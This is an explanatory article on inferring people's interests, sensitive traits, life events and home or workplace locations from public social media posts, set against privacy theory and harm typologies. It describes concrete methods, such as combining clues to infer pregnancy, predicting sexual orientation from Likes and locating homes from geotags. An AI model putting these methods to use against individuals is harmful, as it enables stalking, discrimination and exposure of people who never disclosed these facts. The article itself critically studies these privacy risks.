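# Inferring interests, traits and personal events from public social media posts: privacy harms, research ethics and rules

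## Public posts, inference and the kinds of harm

Inference from public social media posts means using the text, photos, likes and follows that people make public to work out personal facts they never stated. Researchers do it to study personality and illness, companies to choose advertisements, governments to screen travellers, and private individuals to learn who runs an account. Ethicists, courts and regulators disagree about whether people who post publicly give up all claim over what others infer from their posts. Here, a public post is one that anyone can read without the author's approval, whatever audience the author intended.

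### Disclosure and inference

Take an invented example. Over two months a woman with a pseudonymous account writes five posts:

- Even the smell of coffee is too much for me at the moment.
- No running club until winter. Swimming instead, doctor's idea.
- Who wants my festival ticket for August? I'll have my hands full by then.
- The bakery under my flat starts frying doughnuts at five in the morning.
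- Tram 14 is stuck on the bridge again, one stop from home.

Suppose a woman posts that she has gone off coffee, has stopped running and will be busy in August. Each post is harmless on its own and could be explained by a stomach bug, a bad knee or a new job. Together, though, the three posts suggest a pregnancy. Two other posts, combined with a tram map and a list of bakeries, narrow the location of her flat to a few streets.

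Her statement that she lives above a bakery is a disclosure, something personal that the author puts into a post, on purpose or in passing. The pregnancy and the neighbourhood, which she didn't state, are inferences, conclusions that a reader draws from clues. An attribute is the fact to be guessed, such as a pregnancy, an age, a religion or a place of residence.

In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) make a similar distinction for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In "indirect attribute inference", a user has the model deduce an age or a location from innocuous material. In "direct attribute aggregation", the model works as a search engine and collects facts already scattered across the web. In their example of aggregation, a ChatGPT research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment inside a web page's code. The tool didn't have to guess anything, but pet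 names are often answers to password-recovery questions.

This difference affects how well people can protect themselves. They can delete a disclosure they regret, at least from the original page, but an inference may survive the deletion of any one clue, and they often cannot know which posts served as clues.

### How a guess is made

A human reader can guess personal details from a handful of posts. To do this for thousands of accounts, researchers usually start with people whose details they already know, such as volunteers who filled in a questionnaire and shared their account names. They turn each account into a list of signals, such as how often certain words occur, which accounts the person follows and what the photographs contain. A program then fits a model, a formula that weights the signals so that the results match the known details as closely as possible. The researchers test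 the model on volunteers they kept out of the fitting, and can then apply it to strangers.

The model estimates the probability that each stranger has the attribute, and a person has to decide how high that probability must be before anyone acts on it. The signals need no obvious connection with the attribute. If people with some trait follow a particular comedian more often than other people do, the model can treat following that comedian as evidence of the trait. Language models remove much of the labour, since a user can paste in posts and ask for a guess without first gathering labelled examples.

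Several weak clues can add up to strong evidence. Suppose that 4 in 100 women of the invented author's age are pregnant at any given time. Before anyone reads her posts, the odds that she is pregnant are 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. Suppose also that each of the three clues is five times as common among pregnant women as among other women. If the clues are independent of each other, each one multiplies the odds by five. After one clue the odds are 5 to 24, a probability of 17%. The probability rises to 51% after the second clue and 84% after the third.

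Real clues are rarely independent. A stomach illness could explain both the coffee and the doctor's advice, so the estimate should be lower than 84%, though a careless analyst would not notice this.

### How to read the accuracy figures

Studies of inference report their success in several ways, and the choice of measure can make the same system look excellent or poor. Suppose a system examines 1,000 accounts, 50 of which belong to people with the trait in question:

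| | Has the trait | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| System flags the account | 40 | 40 |
| System does not flag it | 10 | 910 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. A system that never flagged anybody would also score 95%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really have the trait, here 40 out of 80, or 50%. Recall is the share of true cases that the system finds, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision matters most for someone the system has flagged, because it gives the chance that the flag is right.

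Precision also depends on how common the trait is. Suppose the same system screens 1,000 accounts, of which only 5 belong to people with the trait. If it finds true cases and raises false alarms at the same rates as before, it will flag about 46 accounts, 4 of them correctly. Precision falls from 50% to about 9%. A model tested on a sample with equal numbers of people with and without the trait can therefore be much less precise when used on the general public.

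Many studies instead report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person with the trait than to a random person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 1,000 accounts in the table form 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, and a model with an AUC of 0.9 would order 42,750 of them correctly. Writers often confuse the AUC with accuracy, the share of people whom the model labels correctly. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya's *Privacy in Public?*, for example, gives "88% accuracy" for a prediction of sexual orientation from Facebook likes, but the original study by Kosinski and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.88.

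### "It was already public"

The usual defence of analysing public posts is that the poster could have restricted the account but did not, so anyone may read the posts and the poster has no expectation of privacy. On this view, the analyst only does more thoroughly what any reader may do.

In 2010, internet ethics scholar Michael Zimmer published a discussion among researchers in *Is it Ethical to Harvest Public Twitter Accounts without Consent?*, and several of them took this view. "Tweets are publications," one wrote. A reader of Zimmer's page added that a fanzine with a hundred subscribers is obscure but still published. Another quoted Twitter's privacy policy, which told users plainly that their posts were public and searchable. European law has a limited version of this idea, an exception for sensitive facts that a person has "manifestly made public".

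The defence has some merit. People do choose the setting, and many of them want strangers to read what they write. Zimmer answered that few users read privacy policies, and that a user who agrees to be visible to people who seek her out has not agreed to have her posts harvested, archived and mined. Three ideas from privacy theory underlie his answer.

Aggregation means combining many harmless pieces of information into something revealing. The American law professor Daniel Solove developed the idea for government records, arguing that scattered details, once assembled, make up a "digital biography" (Solove, 2002). His later article *A Taxonomy of Privacy* adds that the combination can reveal facts the person never expected anyone to learn when she gave up the separate pieces. In a retrospective on TeachPrivacy (2024), his company's site, Solove compares the effect to a Seurat painting, where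 dots together form a picture, and says that people now discuss the same problem as one of algorithms and AI.

The aggregation objection to the "already public" defence is about consent. The woman with the tram and the bakery agreed to publish five remarks but not her pregnancy, and she could not have agreed to that if she never saw that the remarks together revealed it. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya argue more generally that people may accept that each of their tweets is public without knowing what the pattern reveals.

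Taken alone, the argument about aggregation also applies to a friend who reads the same posts and quietly guesses the news, yet hardly anyone would say that the friend did wrong. The argument therefore needs a further reason to treat a data broker differently from the friend.

Practical obscurity is the protection that public information has because finding and combining it takes effort. The phrase comes from a 1989 U.S. Supreme Court case, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee*. Journalists had asked for the FBI's "rap sheet", or criminal-history summary, on a man named Charles Medico. They argued that his arrests and convictions, if he had any, were already on public record somewhere, so his privacy interest in a compilation "approaches zero". The Court called this a "cramped notion of personal privacy". It observed that almost every fact about a person is disclosed to someone at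 some point, so privacy cannot mean total secrecy. It also saw a vast difference between records that a diligent searcher might find in courthouses and police stations around the country and a computerized summary in one place.

The ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests. It interpreted one exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, and the Court noted that whether a person can sue for invasion of privacy or has a constitutional right to privacy is a separate question. The case also concerned files that the government had spent money to compile, whereas a social media platform offers search on its front page.

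That exposes the difficulty with obscurity as a defence, which works only while information takes effort to find. Search engines reduced that effort, and AI agents that compile dossiers on named people are reducing it again. If people may expect only as much privacy as current technology leaves them, the expectation shrinks with every improvement. One of the researchers in Zimmer's discussion said much the same, that anyone who relies on hiding in a crowd must know that a determined person could follow just them. Defenders of obscurity therefore also need to argue that the law should deliberately keep some information hard to find. Solove and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog do so in an article whose abstract appears on TeachPrivacy, arguing that public availability should give no "free pass" to scrapers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk.

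In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) holds that information stays subject to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, and that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks those norms. Norms of appropriateness determine what kind of information belongs in a setting. At a doctor's surgery, for example, patients properly talk about their bodies but not about their salaries (Zimmer, 2005, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*). Norms of distribution determine who may pass the information on, and to whom. Every setting has such norms, even a public street, and Nissenbaum concludes that surveillance in public can violate a right to privacy.

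Later versions of the theory, as Mireshghallah and Li summarise it, describe a flow of information by five things: the sender, the person the information is about, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is passed on. These distinguish the friend from the broker. When the friend guesses the pregnancy, a follower has learned something about an acquaintance from what she posted. When a broker sells the same guess to her employer, the recipient, the type of information and the terms have all changed, even though her posts were always public.

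Critics can fairly reply that nobody knows what the norms of a public post are. People use the same platform to keep a diary, address the public and chat with a few friends. One reader told Zimmer that the web is the most permissive network in the world, and that its users collectively decide what posting there means, so no single author can attach private conditions. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya call the underlying problem "context collapse", in which an online record preserves someone's exact words but loses their context, such as the fact that they were a joke for three followers. In a café, by contrast, people can see who is listening and lower their voices, and the conversation is not preserved.

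The two sociologists also have some evidence that users do not regard posting as final. They rechecked samples of tweets from their own study of the 2020 American election and found that users had since deleted about 22% and closed off the accounts behind another 4%. Election tweets are unusually contentious, so the rate elsewhere is probably lower. Contextual integrity supports a firm judgement where a norm is old and widely shared, as with an employer learning of a pregnancy, but a much less certain one about a researcher counting words in a million tweets.

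### The kinds of harm

American courts often dismiss privacy suits because the plaintiff cannot show harm. Citron and Solove (2022), in *Privacy Harms*, wrote a typology to help judges recognise it, with seven types: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, discrimination and relationship harms, and harms to autonomy, meaning a person's freedom to choose. Inference from posts can cause all of them. In the cases that follow, the harm takes these forms:

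- Exposure: other people learn something the author kept from them, and the author may lose standing, relationships or peace of mind.
- Discrimination: an employer, insurer or landlord treats someone worse because of an inferred trait.
- Manipulation: someone uses an inferred need or weakness to steer a person's decisions without engaging their judgment.
- Fraud and stalking: personal details help a criminal to impersonate a victim, and an address or a daily routine helps an attacker to find one.
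- Self-censorship, which lawyers call a chilling effect: people who expect scrutiny stop saying, asking or joining things that are perfectly lawful.
- Harm from a wrong guess: a person suffers the consequences of a trait they do not have.

Better models do not shrink this list evenly. A more accurate system misjudges fewer people and exposes more of them.

Several of these harms are also hard to prove. Citron and Solove point out that a rejected job applicant cannot know that a hiring service scored intimate information. They also criticize the Supreme Court's treatment of false records in a 2021 case against the credit bureau TransUnion, which had wrongly marked thousands of people as potential terrorists. The Court held that those whose reports had not gone to a third party had suffered no concrete injury. On that reasoning, a false inference in a company's database does not count as an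 injury until the company passes it on.

Legal categories may be a poor guide to what people feel. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) calls Solove's and Citron's frameworks foundational, but notes that they are based on American case law and that empirical studies have found that people experience privacy harms quite differently.

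## Inferring interests from follows, likes and tweets

Interests are the most ordinary thing companies infer from social media. Advertisers pay to reach people who like football or cooking, and platforms use similar labels to choose which posts to recommend. People reveal their interests through what they write and whom they follow. Follows matter because many users only read. A study cited in *What You Like* (2022) found that 44% of Twitter users had never posted a tweet.

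### From follows to interests

Bhattacharya, Zafar and colleagues (2014), in *Inferring User Interests in the Twitter Social Network*, worked out the interests of almost 30 million people without reading their tweets. They used Lists, a Twitter feature that lets anyone group accounts under a name such as "Music and musicians". People make Lists for their own convenience, but thousands of them together form a directory of who is an authority on what. The method has five steps:

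1. Choose a user and collect the accounts that she follows.
2. For each of those accounts, find the Lists that include it and count the topic words in their names and descriptions.
3. Treat the account as an expert on a topic if the topic appears at least 10 times. The Linux Foundation's account, for example, comes out as an expert on "tech", "linux" and "software".
4. Count the experts on each topic among the accounts she follows. Three or more make the topic one of her interests.
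5. Rank her interests by the number of experts.

Suppose a man follows five experts on cycling, three on wine and two on chess. If the profile includes only topics on which he follows at least three experts, it will list cycling first and wine second, and leave out chess. He has written nothing himself, and the labels come from how strangers describe the experts he follows. He could remove wine by unfollowing one wine expert, but only if he knew about the minimum.

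The researchers compared this method with two that use text. Both ran a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. One used up to 3,200 of a user's recent tweets, and the other used tweets from the accounts she followed. Ten volunteers, all researchers at the team's own institutions, ranked the three sets of topics for their own accounts without knowing which method had produced each set. Nine ranked the follow-based topics first for accuracy. The text methods often returned words like "love", "today" and "thanks", which people use frequently whatever their interests.

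Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that the tweets people receive show their interests better than the tweets they write, but the evidence is weak. The ten volunteers were all researchers, which makes the sample small and unusual. When they judged accuracy, five preferred the topics from received tweets, four preferred those from their own tweets, and one ranked them equal.

There is less doubt about how many users the method can cover. It inferred interests for 29.7 million of the 38.4 million users whose data the team gathered, and nearly all the rest were inactive. It could also infer quite specific interests. The volunteers saw both general and niche topics, and all preferred the niche ones, such as "haskell" (a programming language) or "la liga" (the Spanish football league).

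The team put the system on a public website where anyone could type in a Twitter user's name and see that person's interests. According to MPI-SWS's *Who-Likes-What* page, the tool no longer works because of changes since 2023 to Twitter's API, the interface programs use to collect posts in bulk. The changes stopped outsiders from using the method this way, but the platform still has all the data it would need to use it.

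### From words to interests

In *Inferring User Interests in Microblogging Social Networks*, Piao and Breslin (2017) reviewed more than 50 studies, most of them about Twitter, and found that users' own posts were the most common source of information about their interests. One of their examples is a tweet in which the Arsenal footballer Theo Walcott names "Becks" as his inspiration. The simplest programs count the words in a user's tweets, and may give extra weight to words that the user writes often but other people rarely use. Word counts are easy to produce but ambiguous, since "apple" may mean a fruit or a company.

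Other programs link names in a tweet, such as Arsenal and Walcott, to their Wikipedia articles. They can then move up through Wikipedia's categories to English football and then sport, and record an interest the user never mentioned. Some also give older posts less weight, because interests fade.

Researchers have tried several other sources:

- The short biographies of the accounts a person follows. Someone who follows a "User Modeling and Recommender Systems researcher" may well care about recommender systems.
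- The followed accounts themselves, matched to Wikipedia articles. In two studies only 10% and 12.7% of followed accounts had a match.
- News articles and other pages that the tweets link to, which explain short messages.
- The same person's accounts on other networks.

A person's own posts are better evidence about her than other people's posts, but they leave out many of her interests. Followed accounts supply far more material, but much of it is irrelevant, since someone who follows a chemist for the chemistry may not care about the chemist's posts about gardening. Piao and Breslin report that Klout, a company that combined people's accounts from several networks, found little overlap between the interests a person showed on each. Klout therefore learned more by combining the accounts than it could from any one network, which is another example of the aggregation problem.

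It is hard to say which source works best. One study in the survey found that users' own tweets were better than followed accounts' tweets for recommending links, but Bhattacharya's volunteers on balance preferred the opposite. The inferences are also hard to check, because researchers seldom know a stranger's real interests. *What You Like* reports that one early team checked its results by hand for just four users.

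### From interests to sensitive traits

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) showed that private traits can be predicted from a long list of preferences that few people would mind a stranger knowing, such as liking a singer or a snack. The study used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had used a Facebook app called myPersonality and shared their profiles, test results and Likes. A Like recorded approval of a page, such as one for a band, a film or a brand, and Facebook made Likes public by default at the time.

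The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and entered 1 where the person had liked the page and 0 elsewhere. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, compressed the columns into 100 components, each a blend of Likes that tend to go together. For yes-or-no traits they then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a person's scores on the components, C₁ to C₁₀₀, into a probability p:

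log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

Fitting the model determines the weights, β. For traits with fewer known answers, including sexual orientation and parents' separation, the researchers used 30 components. They fitted each model on nine tenths of the volunteers, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every tenth.

| Distinction | AUC | Source of the known answers |
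|---|---|---|
| African American or white | 0.95 | Researchers' judgement of profile pictures |
| Gay or heterosexual, men | 0.88 | "Interested in" field on the profile |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 | Political views on the profile |
| Gay or heterosexual, women | 0.75 | "Interested in" field on the profile |
| Parents together or separated before the user was 21 | 0.60 | Survey of 766 people |

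None of these figures is the percentage of users classified correctly. The abstract can give that impression when it says that the model tells gay from heterosexual men "in 88% of cases", but each case is a pair of one gay and one heterosexual man. Someone using the model outside a test would not have such pairs to compare.

The difference is large because only 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay. A program that labelled every man heterosexual would be right about 95.7% of them. Suppose that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, and that someone sets the cut-off to find half of the gay men. Among 10,000 men in these proportions, a model with an AUC of 0.88 would correctly flag about 215 gay men and wrongly flag about 460 heterosexual men. Its precision would be 32%, and its accuracy would be 93%, lower than the 95.7% achieved by labelling every man heterosexual.

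The model can still do harm. A flagged man in this example is about seven times as likely to be gay as a man picked at random, which would easily be enough for an advertiser to act on and might be enough for a persecutor. Kosinski and colleagues warn that such predictions could threaten a person's freedom or life even when they are wrong. However, the data on orientation came from men who had filled in the "Interested in" field, and the model may do worse on men who hide their orientation.

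Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, such as the one for the No H8 Campaign, so these Likes were strong evidence but helped identify few people. Liking Britney Spears or *Desperate Housewives* was only moderately indicative of being gay, but those pages were popular, and the average volunteer had 170 Likes. Many weak clues can be combined into strong evidence, as in the pregnancy example, so avoiding gay pages would not have kept a user's orientation private. Some clues have no visible connection with the trait. For example, liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence.

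Some traits were much harder to predict. The AUC for parents' separation was 0.60, which is not far above guessing. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) later extended the approach to income in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*. They used Likes and status updates to predict the incomes of 2,623 Americans, with a correlation of up to 0.43, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. That is accurate enough to help sort a large group into richer and poorer, but not to guess one person's salary well.

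### Twitter's advertising categories

Twitter, now X, built interest inference into its advertising business. According to its *Interest and follower look-alikes targeting* page, X offers advertisers 25 interest categories with more than 350 sub-topics. X infers people's interests from whom they follow and what they post, repost and click on.

In 2020 Miranda Wei and colleagues had Twitter users download and examine their own advertising files, which listed their inferred interests and every ad from the previous 90 days, with the criteria that had matched each ad to them. *‘What Twitter Knows’ Extension*, a thesis by co-author Goodman, reports a final sample of 231 people, who had seen 226,303 ads from 9,378 advertisers. An average ad matched its viewer on eight criteria. About 18% of the ads used inferred interests, most often comedy, and 41% used "follower look-alikes", which reach people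 who resemble the followers of a chosen account.

The survey then showed participants entries from their own files. For an inferred interest, it asked whether the label was accurate, whether they could see why Twitter had chosen it, whether they wanted ads picked that way, and whether they were comfortable with it. Accuracy and comfort need separate questions because people may dislike a correct label or not mind a wrong one.

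Participants generally accepted targeting by interest as fair, but they called it unfair to target people by look-alikes, by inferred behaviour such as shopping habits or income, by events, or by lists that advertisers upload. Yet Twitter uses the accounts people follow to infer their interests, and look-alike targeting also seeks people with similar interests. Participants may have found a plain label like "comedy" easier to accept than a resemblance to strangers.

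Seeing the files also made people more suspicious. The share who believed Twitter sold their data rose from 58% to 75%, although nothing in the survey between the two questions was about selling data. Only 14% had ever visited Twitter's settings to view or change their advertising preferences.

Outsiders still can't say how accurate such labels are in general. According to *Into the Unknown* (2026), advertising platforms publish no accuracy estimates for their demographic data, and external audits have produced conflicting results.

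### Language models as profilers

Researchers have recently inferred interests by giving a person's posts to a language model, a technique other teams have used to guess age, income and location. *SocialPersona* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on timelines of up to 200 posts each from ordinary social media users. The models had to name each person's interests in seven areas, such as food, gaming and pets. The researchers scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

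The best model scored 0.87 at detecting a person's broad areas of interest, but the best score for specific interests was 0.41. The models tended to write one or two general labels where the reference profile had several precise ones. They did worst on interests from the last 90 days, with a top score of 0.12. Other AI models and human checkers created the reference profiles, not the users, so the scores measure agreement with outsiders' careful judgments.

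In *StreamProfileBench*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) avoided that weakness by checking predictions against users' later behaviour. They collected posts by 7,451 people on five Chinese platforms and asked 14 models to pick, from a pool of candidates, the topic tags each person would use next. A quarter of the candidates were right, so random picking would find about 25% of the true tags. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, found 52% and the weakest found 25%. All the models kept predicting old interests and were slow to detect new ones.

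Newer models have since overtaken the ones in both tests, so the scores probably understate what is possible now.

### Are interest profiles harmless?

When Twitter introduced interest targeting in 2012, it argued that ads about things people care about were "good for both marketers and users". This argument has some merit, since advertising pays for services that are free to users, most interest labels are trivial, and Wei's participants found this kind of targeting fair.

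People are also less disturbed by inferences than privacy researchers tend to assume. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues showed 18 ChatGPT users what a program had inferred from their chat histories (*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, 2026). The users rated 77% of the 215 inferences accurate and reacted with more curiosity than distress. Chat histories are more private than public posts, so one might have expected a worse reaction.

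The same participants' comfort depended on who used the inferences. It averaged 3.75 out of 5 when the AI platform used an inference to improve its answers, but 2.58 when advertisers used it to target ads. Fourteen of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference about themselves. People weren't always comfortable with accurate inferences, either. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) tested inferences from phone data and found that 65% of the less comfortable responses to accurate inferences cited the sensitivity of the information.

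The claim that profiling is harmless is weakest when a profile can be shared or used for a new purpose. In 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, removed advertisers' options for targeting people by health causes, religion, political beliefs and sexual orientation. European law also restricts advertising based on sensitive traits. But ad delivery still depends on how people behave, so the ads someone sees carry information about that person.

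In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) gave a language model only the ads that 891 Australian Facebook users had seen. The model named the right gender for 75% of them, the right age bracket out of seven for 41%, and the right party preference for 40%. Random guesses in proportion to national figures scored 50%, 15% and 20%. The paper calls the ads a "high-fidelity digital footprint", which is too strong, because the model got party preference wrong for 60% of users and was no better at exact income brackets than always naming the most common one. Still, a browser extension that finds coupons could collect the same ads without the user or Facebook noticing.

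An inference about someone can be a problem because it is useful to advertisers. Kosinski and colleagues suggest, as one benefit of their method, that insurance ads could stress security to emotionally unstable people and potential threats to stable ones. This may make the ads more relevant, but it also uses an inferred weakness to manipulate people.

Users can opt out, but X's *Interest-based opt-out policy* works through settings on each device or browser, so someone who opts out on a phone has to do it again on a laptop.

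## Life events and home addresses revealed by ordinary posts

Interest labels are mostly trivial, but posts about events and places can put someone at risk on the day they appear. Strangers can learn from a holiday photo that a home is empty, and may learn where it is from a series of ordinary tweets. People often announce an event openly without considering who else can read the post. In other cases, a friend reveals it, or strangers infer it from coordinates or the background of a picture.

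### Holidays, drinking and illness

In *Loose tweets*, Mao, Shuai and Kapadia (2011) looked for tweets about holidays, drinking and illness that could hurt the people who wrote them. Holiday plans could help a burglar, signs of drunkenness could embarrass someone in front of an employer, and an insurer could use news of an illness to raise a premium.

A keyword search alone brings up many harmless tweets, since someone who writes "I need a vacation" is probably at home. The researchers used keywords only to collect candidates, then trained a program called a naive Bayes classifier to pick out the sensitive tweets. It multiplies the odds word by word, as in the pregnancy example, and ignores word order, so it gives "I am ill and my sister is not" and "My sister is ill and I am not" the same score. This matters because Mao and colleagues observed that people unwittingly post sensitive information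 about others as well as themselves.

Some researchers look for personal tweets for the public good. CBS News' *This algorithm can tell if you're drunk tweeting* describes how Nabil Hossain and colleagues at the University of Rochester, who wanted to monitor drinking by area, trained a computer to recognise tweets about alcohol. They used more than 11,000 location-stamped tweets from New York City and the county around Rochester. Anyone who sorted the same results by account would have a list of who drank, when and where. Other teams have tried to detect depression from tweets.

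### Life events found through replies

Weddings, new jobs and deaths are harder to find than holidays because people describe them in many ways. A search for "get married" returns posts from people hoping to marry, gossip about film stars and mentions of weddings from years ago. In *Major Life Event Extraction from Twitter based on Congratulations/Condolences Speech Acts*, Li, Ritter and colleagues (2014) noticed that the replies vary far less than the announcements. Whatever the news, friends tend to write "Congratulations" or "Sorry to hear that".

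The team started with four such replies and a collection holding a tenth of all tweets from 2011. They retrieved the tweets that had received these replies and grouped them with a topic model. One researcher named the groups that made sense and threw out the rest. The team then looked at how people replied to further tweets on the same topics, added the useful replies to the list and searched again. After four rounds they had 30 kinds of reply and 42 kinds of event. Birthdays, jobs and weddings were the most common events, but the team also found illness, surgery, lawsuits and deaths.

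The team used about 72,000 of the retrieved tweets to train a program that could then recognise an event in any tweet, even one without replies. A second program checked that the event was the author's own and had really happened, using clues such as tense, the word "I" and expressions like "want to". A third picked out details such as the name of the spouse, employer or university. It had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.86 on the few event types the researchers had labelled for it.

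They tested event detection on about 900 tweets that reported a life event and 60,000 that did not. The system found roughly 430 of the events (recall 0.48) and raised about 265 false alarms (precision 0.62). A program trained directly on hand-labelled tweets, without the replies, had a precision of only 0.13 and a recall of 0.20. The human labellers often disagreed about what counts as a major event, which limits how well any program could score.

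A flag that is wrong 38% of the time is too unreliable for decisions about individuals, but advertisers can tolerate that error rate. Li and colleagues suggested recommending baby products to expectant mothers. Keküllüoğlu, Magdy and Vaniea later found companies already doing something similar, either manually or automatically. In one case, a wedding planner replied to a woman's tweet about booking her venues with congratulations and an offer of a free sample kit.

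Finding life events now takes much less work. *Analyzing the Engagement of Social Relationships During Life Event Shocks* (2023) began with long lists of phrases for breakups, deaths, job losses and crimes, plus another list to discard events that were not recent. *TWICE* (2026), a project that simulates how users' behaviour changes over time, instead prompted a language model to decide whether an event in a tweet was meaningful to the user. If it was, the model had to assign it one of 12 types, such as death, health, legal trouble or relocation, and note any background that explained why it happened.

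### How friends expose someone who stays silent

A reply can reveal an event even when the original announcement is hidden. On Twitter, people can protect their accounts so that only approved followers see their tweets, but a public account's reply to a protected tweet is still public. The invented woman who went off coffee might tell only her approved followers that she is pregnant. If one of them publicly replies, "Can't wait for the baby shower," strangers can learn of the pregnancy from the reply instead of estimating how likely it is.

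Keküllüoğlu, Magdy and Vaniea (2020), in *Analysing Privacy Leakage of Life Events on Twitter*, measured how often tweets reveal the life events of people they mention. Over four months in 2019, they collected tweets containing the exact phrase "happy for you" and removed retweets and tweets that mentioned celebrities or nobody. A topic model assigned about 59,000 of the remaining 635,000 tweets to life events, including births, weddings, cancer in the family, surgery, mental health and matters of sexual orientation or gender. About 51,000 of these mentioned just one person, which made it clear whose event it was. Of those 51,000, about 4,000 (8%) mentioned a protected account.

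These counts are approximate because the researchers did not label the tweets by hand. One example in the "moving" group only advises someone that everybody has to leave home eventually. The phrase is also more common with good news, so the study probably missed most bereavements and redundancies.

Most of the people mentioned did not seem to mind. Those with public accounts liked 62% of the tweets about them that the researchers could check, and 42% of those whose replies could be traced wrote back. But people naturally like kind messages, so a like does not show that they had thought about who else could read the tweet. Months later, 6.6% of all the accounts mentioned had disappeared, compared with 12.8% of those mentioned in tweets about surgery. Some of those people may have left to protect their privacy, but Twitter may also have suspended accounts for other reasons.

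Friends can reveal information about a person without mentioning her. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, asked how well an ideal program could predict someone's next word from her own past tweets, or from her friends' tweets alone. They gathered 30.9 million posts by 13,905 people, arranged as 927 users and the 15 accounts each user mentioned most.

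They began with the entropy rate, h, which measures in bits how uncertain the next word remains once the earlier text is known. A typical user's rate was about 6.6 bits. That is the uncertainty of choosing among 2^6.6, or about 97, equally likely words, although an average user had a vocabulary of around 5,000. A result called Fano's inequality converts h and the vocabulary size N into Π, the highest share of words that any program could predict correctly:

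h = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

With h = 6.6 and N = 5,000, Π is about 54%, close to the 53% average that the researchers found. They then replaced the user's past tweets with those of her contacts, and eight or nine contacts were enough to match the accuracy achievable from her own tweets. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of contacts gave a ceiling of 60.8%, compared with 64.0% with her own tweets included. The ratio of these two figures gives the paper's best-known result, that contacts' tweets alone provide 95% of the achievable accuracy.

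Bagrow and colleagues conclude that a platform could in principle profile someone who has deleted her account or never joined, but their control tests make this less alarming. When they replaced the friends with random users, or with random posts from the same times, the ceiling was still 51.2% (80% of 64.0%), and real friends added only about ten percentage points. Much of what friends seem to reveal is therefore ordinary English and the day's news.

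The study also predicts words, and correctly predicting a common word such as "the" reveals nothing private about the writer. It covers only Twitter users whose mentions showed who their contacts were, whereas a platform would first have to find out who a non-user's friends are. Earlier work that Keküllüoğlu and colleagues cite gives better evidence about personal traits. In that work, researchers inferred people's age, gender, religion, diet and personality using only the tweets that mentioned them, so people could not have prevented this by deleting their own posts.

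### Homes, workplaces and clinics

Some tweets, whatever their subject, carry a geotag, which records where the author was. It may name a city or give coordinates accurate to a few metres. MIT News reported research from MIT and Oxford which found that as few as eight geotagged tweets from a single day could be enough to reveal someone's home and workplace.

Drakonakis, Ilia and colleagues (2019) ran the largest test, reported in *Please Forget Where I Was Last Summer*. In November 2016 they collected the accounts of about 290,000 people tweeting from the mainland United States. About 30% had at least one tweet with exact coordinates attached. The team's program, LPAuditor, grouped each person's tweets by place and identified the likely home and workplace from the times of activity, without using the tweets' text.

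To check LPAuditor's results, two researchers spent more than six weeks reading tweets in which people said they were at home or at work. They established the homes of 2,047 people and the workplaces of 390. LPAuditor correctly identified 92.5% of the homes and 55.6% of the workplaces. Workplaces were harder to identify because people tweeted less from them, and because a gym or a favourite café can produce a similar pattern of tweets.

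Posting less often gave people little protection. LPAuditor found 92.9% of homes among people with only 10 to 250 geotagged tweets. Even a much simpler rule from earlier research found about 70% of homes in the same data. LPAuditor also located the homes of 171 of 183 people in the test who did not give their full name on Twitter, and anyone who has an address can often find out who lives there.

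The 92.5% figure comes from people who had tweeted that they were at home, and they may be more open than average, so the researchers also checked 100 other users. They confirmed the program's answer for 89 homes and could not tell for the other 11. Its workplace answers were right for 45 users and wrong for 30, with 25 unclear. The method therefore seems to work beyond the original group, at least for people who attach coordinates to their tweets.

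LPAuditor also looked for visits to places connected with health, religion, and sex or nightlife. About 71% of the 2,047 people had tweeted from within 25 metres of such a place. In a city, someone that close may only have been walking past, so the program also checked whether the tweets contained related words. This left 545 probable visits, of which the researchers judged 438 (80%) correct. Most concerned health.

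One person complained about a doctor in a post whose coordinates pointed to the office of a mental health professional. Another complained about blood tests while at a rehabilitation centre. In both cases, the location revealed something more specific and much more sensitive than what the person had written. When the researchers ignored the words and used only repeated or long stays, the program still linked 29.5% of users to a sensitive place, though with less certainty.

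### Changes to location settings

Many of these people had not chosen to publish their coordinates. Until April 2015, Twitter's apps attached exact coordinates to a tweet even when the author had tagged only a city. Neither the app nor the website displayed them, but anyone who collected tweets through the API received them. Drakonakis and colleagues trace the practice back to 2010. With these coordinates, the number of people whose home or workplace they could identify rose almost 15-fold.

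In April 2015, new versions of Twitter's apps made users opt in to sharing exact coordinates for each tweet. The share of all tweets with coordinates then fell from 25% to 1.35%. People kept tagging cities and neighbourhoods, so they evidently wanted to say roughly where they were without giving an address. This weakens the argument that people who post publicly have accepted the consequences, because most users declined to publish their coordinates once they had a real choice.

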